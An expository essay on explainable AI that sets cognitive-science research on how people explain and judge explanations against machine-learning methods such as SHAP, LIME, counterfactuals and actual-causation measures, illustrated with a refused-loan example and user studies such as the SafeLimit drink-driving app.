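# What Cognitive Scientists and Machine-Learning Researchers Can Learn from One Another About Explainable AI

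## The two fields and what each calls an explanation

Explainable AI is research on methods that make the decisions or workings of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, in which engineers supply examples instead of writing the rules a program follows. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Anyone with access can read the parameters, but they mean nothing to a patient or a judge, and usually very little to the engineer. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, has faced a similar problem for much longer. Researchers can't read a person's reasoning directly from the brain, so they infer it from what people get right and wrong and how long they take.

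In September 2022 Birkbeck, University of London, hosted a two-day workshop on how people respond to explainable AI. The first day closed with a panel on what cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers can learn from each other about the subject. Marko Tešić moderated the discussion among four panellists. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist, runs experiments on how people think about what might have been, including how they respond to explanations of this kind for an AI system's decisions. Hana Chockler, a computer scientist, computes explanations of what image classifiers do, using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of when one event caused another. Noah Goodman builds mathematical models of human reasoning and language use. Andrew Lampinen, of the AI company DeepMind, studies neural networks, including how they benefit from explanations during learning.

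The organisers of Birkbeck's *Workshop on Human Behavioral Aspects of (X)AI* thought machine-learning researchers were automating the production of explanations without looking closely enough at how these affect recipients' beliefs. They also thought psychologists knew a good deal about explanation and trust but had only just started working on AI.

Part of the trouble is that the two fields use the word "explanation" differently. In machine learning, an explanation is usually an object that an algorithm outputs, such as a set of numbers or a coloured picture. Psychologists mostly mean something one person does for another, which can fail if the other person doesn't understand. Cognitive scientists also use the word for their own theories of why people behave as they do.

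### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone who scores above 0.20. An applicant with debts of £9,000 and one missed payment scores 0.30 and asks why she was refused. (All the figures here are invented.)

The bank could give her a list of feature weights, where a feature is any input to the model. The average applicant scores 0.10. Her missed payment added 0.11, her debts 0.08 and her short time in her job 0.03, while her income subtracted 0.02, so her score is 0.30. If the bank used an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points, this list would be the model itself. A neural network doesn't work like that, so a further calculation is needed to divide the score among the features. The widely used SHAP method adds the features in every possible order (in practice, a sample of orders)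 and averages the difference each one makes. The weight of feature *i* is the average of *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*), where *f* is the model's output and *S* is the set of features already added.

Or the bank could give her a simplified substitute model. The best-known method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. The algorithm makes up many applicants by varying her details, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the made-up applicants who most resemble her. The formula *g* minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *L* is the mismatch between *g* and the network *f*, *π* is the weighting by resemblance and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. For her, the formula might be risk ≈ 0.30 + 0.11 for each further missed payment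 + 0.02 for each further £1,000 of debt. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call this family of methods "model induction", since the researcher infers an approximate, readable model from experiments on a black box. The approximation holds for applicants close to her and may be badly wrong for somebody else. LIME's formula is also a list of weights, so the two kinds of explanation overlap, but the substitute also lets her put in new numbers.

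A counterfactual explanation states how the decision would have differed had some input been different. For example, with debts of £3,500, she would have got the loan. The substitute formula puts the threshold at £4,000 (0.30 less five times 0.02). The counterfactual comes from a search on the network itself, so the £500 difference is the substitute's error. This kind of explanation is short and gives her something to do. But there are usually many true counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to give her. "With no missed payment, you would have got the loan" may be just as true, but it is no use to her now.

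The last option is an account of internal mechanism. Researchers might find a group of units in the network that become active when a recent job change coincides with a missed payment. If switching those units off lowers her score, that is evidence that they helped to produce it. Gunning and Aha describe a similar project at Charles River Analytics. The team looks for how a network represents concepts that a user has named, runs experiments that systematically include or remove each concept, and builds a causal model from the results.

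For images, the usual counterpart of a list of feature weights is the saliency map, an overlay marking the regions that most influenced a model's classification. One way to make the map for a photograph classified as "horse" is to compute how much a small change to each pixel would change the "horse" score, and to colour the pixels accordingly. Saliency maps are most useful when they show that a model relies on something other than the object itself. One classifier of the 2010s, for example, had picked up on a copyright tag that happened to accompany horse pictures, and a faithful map would highlight that tag. When a map highlights the horse's head, the viewer still has to guess whether the ears, the bridle or the brown colour mattered.

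### Faithful, understood, satisfying

People judge explanations by at least three standards, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced a system's output. Understanding is how well the recipient grasps the system's behavior. A researcher can check it with a prediction test, in which the loan applicant sees the details of another case and predicts the network's output. Satisfaction is whether she finds the explanation clear and helpful, and researchers generally measure it by asking her.

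A unit-by-unit description of the bank's network would be completely faithful but wouldn't help her understand the decision. A letter about "insufficient credit history" might satisfy her completely even if it had nothing to do with the calculation. Gunning and Aha's framework for evaluating explanations has separate categories for user satisfaction, the user's understanding of the system (including predictions of what it will do), task performance, appropriate trust, and the ability to find and correct errors. These all concern the person, and a system could do well on most of them with inaccurate explanations of how it works, so faithfulness needs to be checked separately.

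David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves and why that is the right problem, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register. The problem is addition, because that is how prices combine. The procedure works on digits and carries, and the parts may be cogs or chips. Two registers can produce the same totals by different procedures, so the totals alone don't show which procedure a register uses.

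Feature weights, LIME's substitute model and the counterfactual all describe which outputs go with which inputs, and many different procedures could produce the same pattern. The account of mechanism describes the procedure itself. None of the four explains the "why" of Marr's top level, which here is why a missed payment should count against anyone, and that may well be what the applicant wanted to know. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that a person may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions are consistent with a legal or moral code.

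Besides the bank's model, we need to distinguish mental models from cognitive models. The applicant's mental model is her picture of how the lending system works after she reads the bank's letter. Perhaps she thinks that any missed payment counts against her, however old. She uses this mental model to predict what will happen if she applies again, and it may be wrong. A cognitive model is a scientist's mathematical or computational description of the processes behind a system's behaviour. For example, a psychologist might write an equation for how people revise their beliefs after reading a counterfactual, and test it against what several hundred applicants go on to predict. A program can do an expert's job without being a cognitive model of the expert. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who built an early medical program, wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a rule-based consulting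 program need not be a psychological model.

### Contact between the fields, from MYCIN to 2019

MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections, was one of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose builders wrote down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. When MYCIN requested information, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that needed the answer. The explanation was therefore completely faithful to the program's reasoning. But when William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program, GUIDON, he found that the printed rules taught them surprisingly little. His favourite example is "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation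 and Tutoring*, Clancey adds that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since a few more steps on tetracycline lead into the theory of chemical bonds. In his view, an explanation is satisfying when it reaches concepts the student already has, even if it is false. Generations of medical students used "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

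William Swartout reached a similar conclusion by studying a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run it and ask their questions aloud. When they asked how the program calculated a figure, it could answer by translating its own code into English. It could not answer those who asked why it was reducing a dose. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The translated code always matched what the program did, but it included bookkeeping steps that were more likely to confuse a physician than to help. Text that a programmer had written in advance was easier to read, but it could stop matching the code if someone changed one and not the other. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program from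 medical facts and principles and recorded how each step followed from them, so that the reasons were available when a physician asked.

These computer scientists ran into psychological questions, mostly without psychologists to help. By 1993, Clancey thought the early work had wrongly treated explanation as the transfer of knowledge from an expert to someone who lacked it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he described it instead as something the two parties construct together. But interest was fading by then. Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" of roughly two decades, in which researchers produced little that was new.

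Machine learning revived interest in the subject, and DARPA, an American military research agency, paid for much of the new work. Gunning's 2016 briefing for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, already included a "Psychological Model of Explanation" among the technical areas. The programme started in May 2017 with eleven teams to build explainable systems and one to work on the psychology. Clancey, a veteran of MYCIN, was in the psychology group and now advised people who worked on deep networks. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, he lists the group's other members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. The evaluation plan looks like a psychology experiment. Users were to do a task under four conditions: with explanations, with partial explanations, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not produce any. Mueller and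 colleagues also urged AI researchers to report participants, instructions and control conditions as experimental psychologists do, which suggests that many were not doing so. Hoffman, in *Challenges for Explainable AI*, lists ignorance of the field's history among the traps researchers fall into.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist outside the psychology group, made the case to the wider field in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that circulated from 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. He complained that most researchers had only their own intuition of what a good explanation is. Confalonieri, Besold and colleagues organised a symposium on the same question, *What makes a good explanation?*, at the Cognitive Science Society's 2019 meeting, and considered the question still unanswered.

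The speakers they brought together had different ideas about what the criteria should be. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, argued that scientists who use an AI system need more access to its functional structure than other users do. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo wanted researchers to first say which goal an explanation is meant to serve. She also saw the way people explain things, including its faults, as a constraint on any design. Patrick Shafto treated the problem as one of teaching, using a mathematical theory of how a teacher chooses examples for a learner. Confalonieri and Tillman Weyde extracted decision trees from neural networks and used both objective measures and people's own reports to test whether people understood the trees.

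## Laboratory studies of how people explain

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He reported four main findings and believed that most people working on AI knew none of them. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They select a few causes from many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit their explanations to the listener.

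### Why this rather than that

The right answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" depends on what the person asking expected her to do instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if he expected her to leave the door shut, but a poor one if he expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. On his account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

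This can make explaining much easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A full account of why it labelled a picture "spider" would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. But if the user only wants to know why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to mention that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

Chin-Parker and Cantelon used robots from different categories to test the idea that people explain things by contrasting them with alternatives. Some participants described the robots, and others explained why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, however, argue that a curious person may ask why a plain fact is so with no alternative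 in mind, and that a good answer then follows the whole chain of causes.

Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish several kinds of contrast. The loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than lending to her, why it refused her when it accepted her brother, or why it refused her this year when it accepted her last year. Her missed payment answers the first question, but not the second if her brother missed one as well. Miller therefore advises designers to ask for the foil or infer it, and then to report the difference between the two cases, because two complete explanations would leave her to find the difference herself. If she only asks "why?", the program can compare her with the normal case. Miller suggests this for a program that diagnoses glaucoma, which could compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease.

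### Choosing among many causes

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a short story in which a Mr Jones drives through a yellow light and dies when a teenager on drugs hits him with a truck. The psychologist Denis Hilton later drew a diagram of the story with more than 20 events and 30 causes. In one version Jones takes an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in another he takes his usual route but leaves work early. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read about the unusual route tended to change the route, and the others tended to change the time. When participants took the side of the teenager's family instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

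When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they also prefer to change things that someone chose to do. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home late and finds his wife dying. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. McCloy and Byrne (the Birkbeck panellist) then wrote a version with several choices, including a visit to his parents and a stop for a burger. Participants were more likely to name a choice as a cause if they thought it was inappropriate, as with the burger.

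An "if only" thought isn't quite an explanation, but Hilton and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to rate explanations. In their story, an accident happened on an icy road. The water had come from a person who sprayed the road deliberately, a person who put it there unintentionally, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

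Miller advises using these preferences to choose which causes a program reports. He knew of no AI study that had done so. An explanation chosen this way could look very different from a list of feature weights. In the loan example, the applicant's short time in her job added less to her score than her debts or her missed payment. But if she left her old job by choice, her short time in the new one is the sort of cause that people pick out.

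### Probable, simple and rival causes

Miller's heading for his third finding is "Probabilities probably don't matter". He means that a statistic makes a poor explanation by itself, though a good explanation should still be true, or at least likely. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Miller also borrows an example from Josephson and Josephson, in which someone draws a ball from a bag that holds only red balls. The bag's contents explain why the person drew a red ball, but the ball itself is red because somebody painted it, not because the others in the bag are red.

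This last case matters more for machine learning than Miller's heading suggests. If the bank's network learned from records in which people with missed payments often defaulted, that statistic is one of the causes of its output. It is therefore a fair answer to an applicant who asks why the program refused them, though it doesn't explain why they would default. A designer who took Miller's heading too literally would omit the statistic even when explaining the refusal.

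People also weigh simplicity as well as likelihood when they judge explanations. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl who had gained weight, felt tired and suffered from nausea. People preferred pregnancy as an explanation for all three symptoms to a combination of too little exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. They may have preferred it because it was simpler, or because they thought it more probable than the three other causes together. Tania Lombrozo, who later spoke at the 2019 symposium on good explanations, separated these possibilities by telling participants how common each disease was. To use invented figures, suppose that 1 person in 100 has disease A, which causes both of a patient's symptoms, while 1 in 5 has disease B and 1 in 5 has disease C, which cause one symptom each. If B and C are independent, 1 person in 25 has both, so the pair is four times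 as likely as A.

Without such figures, Lombrozo's participants chose the single disease. With them, the preference weakened, but people still switched to the pair only when it was much more likely. When she directly gave them the probability of having both diseases, the preference weakened further, so part of it seems to have come from difficulty with the arithmetic. But when Zemla and colleagues used everyday questions, such as why China's population kept rising under its one-child policy, participants preferred answers with several causes. Lombrozo's results therefore don't show that a bank should always give one reason.

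People often become less confident in one cause when they learn of another, which psychologists call causal discounting. Suppose a man finds his lawn wet and concludes that his new sprinkler works, then hears that it rained in the night and becomes less sure. His doubt is partly justified. If it rains on 30% of nights, the sprinkler has a 50% chance of working, and either is enough to wet the lawn, then the wet lawn raises the probability that the sprinkler worked from 0.50 to 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. The news of the rain brings it back to 0.50, so he would be wrong to conclude that the sprinkler had failed. In 1983, Rumain and colleagues showed that mentioning an alternative cause can be enough to produce this effect. They told people "if it rained, the lawn was wet" and that the lawn was wet, and many inferred that it had rained. Far fewer did so when the experimenters added a second sentence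 about a sprinkler.

If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment, and she knows that she also has large debts, she may discount the stated reason in the same way. The bank could avoid this by citing both. But if either alone would have been enough for a refusal, it isn't obvious which of them caused it.

### Two causes, each sufficient

A second hypothetical applicant has missed a payment and owes £12,000. His bank has simpler rules and refuses anyone who has missed a payment or owes more than £10,000. Under the usual counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. But the bank would have refused him for his debts even if he had not missed the payment, and for the missed payment even if his debts had been below the limit. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither caused the refusal.

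Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation solves the problem. Write *M* = 1 for a missed payment, *D* = 1 for debts over the limit and *R* = 1 for a refusal. The bank's rule is *R* = *M* or *D*, and all three variables are 1. Under their 2005 definition, *M* = 1 is a cause of *R* = 1 if it meets three conditions:

1. The applicant really did miss a payment and the bank really did refuse him.
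2. There is some setting of the other variables, which need not be the actual one, under which the refusal depends on *M*. Here the setting is *D* = 0. With *D* at 0, the bank refuses him if *M* is 1 and accepts him if *M* is 0. As a safeguard, *M* = 1 must also still lead to a refusal when *D* goes back to its actual value, and it does.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The missed payment therefore counts as a cause, and by the same argument, so do the debts. The two together don't count as another cause, because each is already a cause on its own. But in 2015 Halpern proposed a revised definition in which the other variables may only be held at their actual values. Under that definition, the pair is the cause, and each ground is only part of it.

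Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how responsible a factor is for an outcome. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. The second applicant's debts would have to change before the decision depended on his missed payment, so *k* = 1 and the missed payment has a responsibility of 1/2. For the first applicant, lower debts alone would have reversed the decision, so *k* = 0 and her debts have a responsibility of 1. In an election that someone wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

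Chockler, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun applied this to image classifiers in 2021. Their program divides a photograph into a few regions, covers different combinations of them and records whether the label changes. For each region, *k* is the smallest number of other regions that the program has to cover before covering this one changes the label. It then divides the most responsible regions into smaller pieces and repeats the process, using many random divisions of the photograph. Finally, it starts with a blank image and restores pixels, most responsible first, until the classifier produces the original label. These restored pixels are the explanation. If a classifier can recognise a horse from its head alone or its legs alone, covering one region at a time would suggest that neither matters, while Chockler's measure gives each a responsibility of 1/2.

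Psychologists have used the same theory to predict how people judge causes and responsibility. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, including Noah Goodman of the Birkbeck panel, showed people two colliding balls, one of which then went through a gate or missed it. Eye tracking showed that people also looked along the path that ball would have taken without the collision. They would only have needed to watch the collision if they judged causation as some philosophers define it, as a transfer of energy between objects that touch. In another study, Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams play a game in which each member counted the triangles in a picture and the team won or lost on their combined accuracy. Players then rated how responsible each member was for the result. A modified form of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than either the simple counterfactual test or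 a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

However, the formula ignores whether an act broke a rule, which affects how people judge causes. In a story used by Samland and Waldmann, a professor and an assistant each take a pen and no pens remain. Only the assistant had permission. Both acts were necessary for the shortage, so both have a responsibility of 1, but participants rated the professor's act as more than three times as strong a cause. When breaking a rule led to a good result, the difference was small. Hilton thinks that people in such studies hear "cause" as something like "morally or institutionally responsible". Kirfel and colleagues reported in 2022 that people favour the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary, but the normal one when either is sufficient. A program that always reported the most unusual cause would therefore go against people's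 preferences in the second applicant's case.

### Explaining to a particular person

Miller's fourth finding comes largely from Hilton, who described explanation as a conversation. Cooperative speakers generally follow rules that the philosopher Paul Grice set out: they say what they believe to be true, say only as much as the listener needs, stay relevant, and are clear. Slugoski and colleagues tested whether explanations follow these rules. Their participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George himself, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups chose causes that they thought the partner didn't know.

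Listeners rely on the same rules, so extra information can distort their judgment. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme. In a later study, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the facts had been picked at random. People had evidently assumed that nobody would mention a fact unless it mattered. A bank that lists twenty feature weights, most of them tiny, may lead readers to underrate the two that decided the case.

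Halpern and Pearl also included the listener in their formal theory. They represent what the listener knows as the set of situations he considers possible. An explanation is a fact that would be an actual cause if it were true, and learning it rules out some of those situations. If the second applicant knows about his debts but has forgotten an unpaid phone bill, the bill is the explanation for him, while the debts are the explanation for his wife, who knows about the bill but not the debts.

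Miller wants programs to keep track of what they have already told the user and to answer follow-up questions. He also warns that explaining every decision, whether or not anyone asks, could become a distraction as users learn how the system behaves. But a system that converses with users may end up arguing as well as explaining. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, illustrate the difference with a mouse. The mouse explains the bite marks in a piece of cheese, which everyone can already see, while the bite marks are an argument that there is a mouse. The loan applicant already knows that the bank refused her. If the bank writes to convince her that it was right, its letter is an argument, and the most convincing reasons may have played no part in the calculation.

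### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's 2002 experiments suggest that people are bad at judging how well they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these work, with each step causing the next. When they rated their understanding of those four again, their ratings fell.

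Participants then answered a diagnostic question about each device, such as how to pick a cylinder lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Such questions are hard to answer without knowing the mechanism, and participants' ratings dropped further. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated themselves once more, judging that their original understanding had been shallow and that they now understood the device much better.

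Rozenblit and Keil found more overestimation for mechanisms than for facts like national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures like cooking pasta. This suggests that the procedure did not simply make people more modest, since that should have lowered their ratings equally for every kind of knowledge. One possible reason, suggested in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. "How does this work?" can mean either. It is less clear what people learn when they try to explain. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people may be learning that they overrate themselves in general, as well as noticing a particular gap in what they know about zips.

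Researchers have since found the same illusion in people who use AI systems. This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped them. A prediction test checks how well people understand an AI system, much as Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic question checked how well they understood a lock.

### From human habits to design rules

Evidence about how people explain things does not establish that machines should explain them the same way. Miller infers that they should, relying partly on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the kind of explanation they get from one another. De Graaf and Malle may be right about what people expect. But many of the experiments recorded only which causes people mentioned or how highly they rated an explanation, often after reading a very short story,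 so the results do not show whether a recipient could go on to predict what the system will do.

Some of people's explanatory habits are also mistakes. Cimpian and Salomon argue that people favour features inherent in a thing because these come to mind most easily. Someone explaining her fear of spiders will probably mention the spiders' legs rather than her parents' fear of them, even though the fear tends to run in families. Bekele and colleagues built this bias into a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its explanations use inherent features such as age or hair colour when it decides that the photographs show different people, and things like clothing when it decides that they show the same person. The researchers wanted to make the explanations more acceptable, but the explanations would still be wrong unless those features also determined the program's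 decision.

A familiar, selective explanation can satisfy the recipient without being faithful. Miller's own advice sometimes favors such explanations. If the goal is trust, he writes, designers might rank simplicity, generality and agreement with the user's beliefs as high as likelihood, or even higher. He also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. Given Rozenblit and Keil's results, nobody should count on recipients to notice whether an explanation is faithful. Experts may not notice either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues on philosophical grounds that people often feel they understand something when they don't, possibly in science as well.

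One argument for selective explanations is that a faithful explanation doesn't explain anything if nobody understands it. *Explanation Perspectives from the Cognitive Sciences* (2020) gives the example of a rule that refuses a loan "if w1 < 0.02 and w2 > 0.4". An engineer might use the rule to find a bug, but the applicant has no idea what w1 is. Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, calls explanations necessarily incomplete, often dramatically so among laypeople, so a selective explanation isn't flawed just because it leaves something out.

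I think both sides have a point, because leaving out true causes is different from putting in false ones.

A program can work out which alternative the applicant has in mind, find the inputs that made the difference, and check each one on the network before reporting it. This uses what psychologists have learned about contrast without making the explanation less faithful. A program that chose the simplest or most agreeable story regardless of what the network did could give an unfaithful explanation. Even an explanation that lists only true causes can mislead by leaving others out. A bank that mentioned only the applicant's new job, for example, would be hiding the two larger reasons.

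Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of why a program had recommended particular songs. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave users the best mental models, but took more effort than some users thought worthwhile. Complete explanations that contained some inaccuracies reduced trust, but improved mental models more than accurate explanations that left out causes. Users liked the accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. This is one study of a low-stakes task, but it is evidence against treating Miller's second finding as a rule that one or two causes are always enough.

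## Experiments in which people receive explanations of AI decisions

Suppose the bank in the loan example wants to know whether its explanations help the applicants it refuses. It could give counterfactual explanations to one group of them and feature weights to another, then compare the groups. But it would first have to decide what to measure, and which type of explanation does better may depend on that choice.

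The most direct check on understanding is the prediction test, in which people predict the network's output and are scored on the share of predictions that match it. Some researchers instead ask people whether a particular change to an applicant's details would alter the decision. Lage and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate on these questions, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

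In a joint decision task, a person makes the decision with the AI system's help. A loan officer might see the network's estimate of an applicant's risk, with or without an explanation, and then give her own estimate, which the researcher compares with what the borrower did. The researcher can also measure how far she follows the network, often with the weight of advice, |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|, where *u*₁ is her estimate before seeing the network's, *m* is the network's and *u*₂ is her final one. If she starts at 0.10, sees that the network puts the risk at 0.30 and settles on 0.20, the weight is 0.5. Following the network is over-reliance only when the network is wrong, so researchers need to include such cases to detect it.

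Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate their agreement with statements about how satisfying an explanation is or how much they trust the system, often on scales that Hoffman's group developed for the DARPA programme.

All of these measures need a comparison group. People who watch a system make forty decisions will learn something from the decisions alone, and a group that gets no explanations shows how much. But this group also has less to read and may pay less attention. Some researchers therefore use a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no reasons, such as "the network refused you after analysing your application". If people rate the real explanation no higher than the placebo, they probably just liked being given an explanation, whatever it said.

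### The drink-driving app

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, combined a prediction test with ratings. They recruited 127 people online to try SafeLimit, a simulated app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person has eaten. In the training phase, participants read descriptions of 40 drinkers, guessed the app's decision for each and then saw the right answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and the control group saw only a description ("John is over the limit"). In the testing phase, everyone predicted the app's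 decisions for 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

| Group | People | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, which received no reasons, but the gain was only about four more correct answers out of 80. The causal group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that causal explanations improved prediction. It also did not differ significantly from the counterfactual group, but failing to find a difference between two groups of about forty people doesn't show that they are the same. The common summary that both kinds of explanation improved prediction equally therefore goes further than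 the data.

The ratings differed much more. People who received counterfactual explanations found them more satisfying, and trusted the app more, than people who received causal ones. But the control group's ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so people may have disliked the causal explanations as much as they liked the counterfactual ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that the ratings differed because the causal explanation repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual supplies a new one. The reader in effect gets an extra example, just across the legal limit.

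All three groups got better with practice at questions about gender and stomach contents, but not at questions about weight, units or drinking time. Gender and stomach contents have only two values each, while drinking time took 60 different values in the materials. Warren and colleagues point out that the programs that generate counterfactuals do not account for this difference. Applicants may find it easier to understand that their credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than that it must go from 3.4 to 4.6.

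Byrne and another colleague then ran four experiments in which neither kind of explanation contained a number. Participants read either that Zoe "would have been over the limit, if she had drunk more units" or that she "was under the limit, because she drank few units". Half of them used SafeLimit, and the other half used ChemSafe, a fictional app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. The researchers made ChemSafe's cases by relabelling the drinkers' details with technical terms, so both apps followed the same logic.

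In the first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted equally well with both. Familiarity improved accuracy, which was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals. The researchers had expected counterfactuals to have an advantage because they make people think of both what happened and what might have happened, whereas a causal statement at first brings only one possibility to mind. In eye-tracking studies, people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities.

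Counterfactual explanations may have helped in the second experiment, in which 173 people imagined that each new set of details was their own and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app significantly more often, but the effect was small. The type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Counterfactuals worked better for people who were under the limit, and causal explanations worked better for people who were over it. In both cases, the better explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit, so participants may have responded to the mention of danger rather than to the word "if". The researchers also left out 49 people with strong views, for example that nobody should drive after even one drink, so the result may not apply to the most cautious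 drivers.

The last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed every decision and explanation, so SafeLimit might report that someone was under the limit because he had drunk on an empty stomach. The preference for counterfactuals disappeared. Participants correctly predicted the alcohol app's decisions only 42% or 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the chemical app's about half the time. They had just seen 16 of the alcohol app's reversed decisions, but they still predicted what a sensible app would decide. None of the four experiments had a group without explanations, so they show which kind worked better but not whether either was better than no explanation.

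### Feeling informed

Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who used an AI system that predicts whether borrowers will default. Like Rozenblit and Keil's participants with zips and locks, users thought they understood the system better than they did, and became less sure when tested. A prediction test with feedback may therefore help users as well as researchers, because it shows users what they have missed.

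Asking users to explain the system may be less effective. Cadario and colleagues asked people to explain how a doctor decides whether a skin blemish might be cancerous, and people realised they understood this less well than they had thought. Explaining how an AI system makes the same decision had a weaker effect, perhaps because people had claimed to understand less about the AI system in the first place.

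The illusion of understanding is more serious when people act on a system's advice. Van der Waa and colleagues tested a simulated app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. Some users saw a rule that explained why the app had recommended one dose rather than another. They rated their understanding of the app higher than users without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting what it would recommend, which the ratings alone would not have shown. They also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong.

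An explanation that describes the system correctly can still give people a mistaken belief about the world. Suppose the bank's network has learned that people who recently changed jobs default more often. An applicant who reads "if you had stayed in your job, you would have got the loan" may conclude that changing jobs makes people default, although the network has only picked up a correlation. In two experiments with 364 people in total, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that counterfactual explanations do lead people to see the system's inputs as causes in the real world. Warning people that AI systems capture correlations that may not be causal reduced the effect. Prediction tests would miss this mistake, because someone who makes it can still predict the network's decisions.

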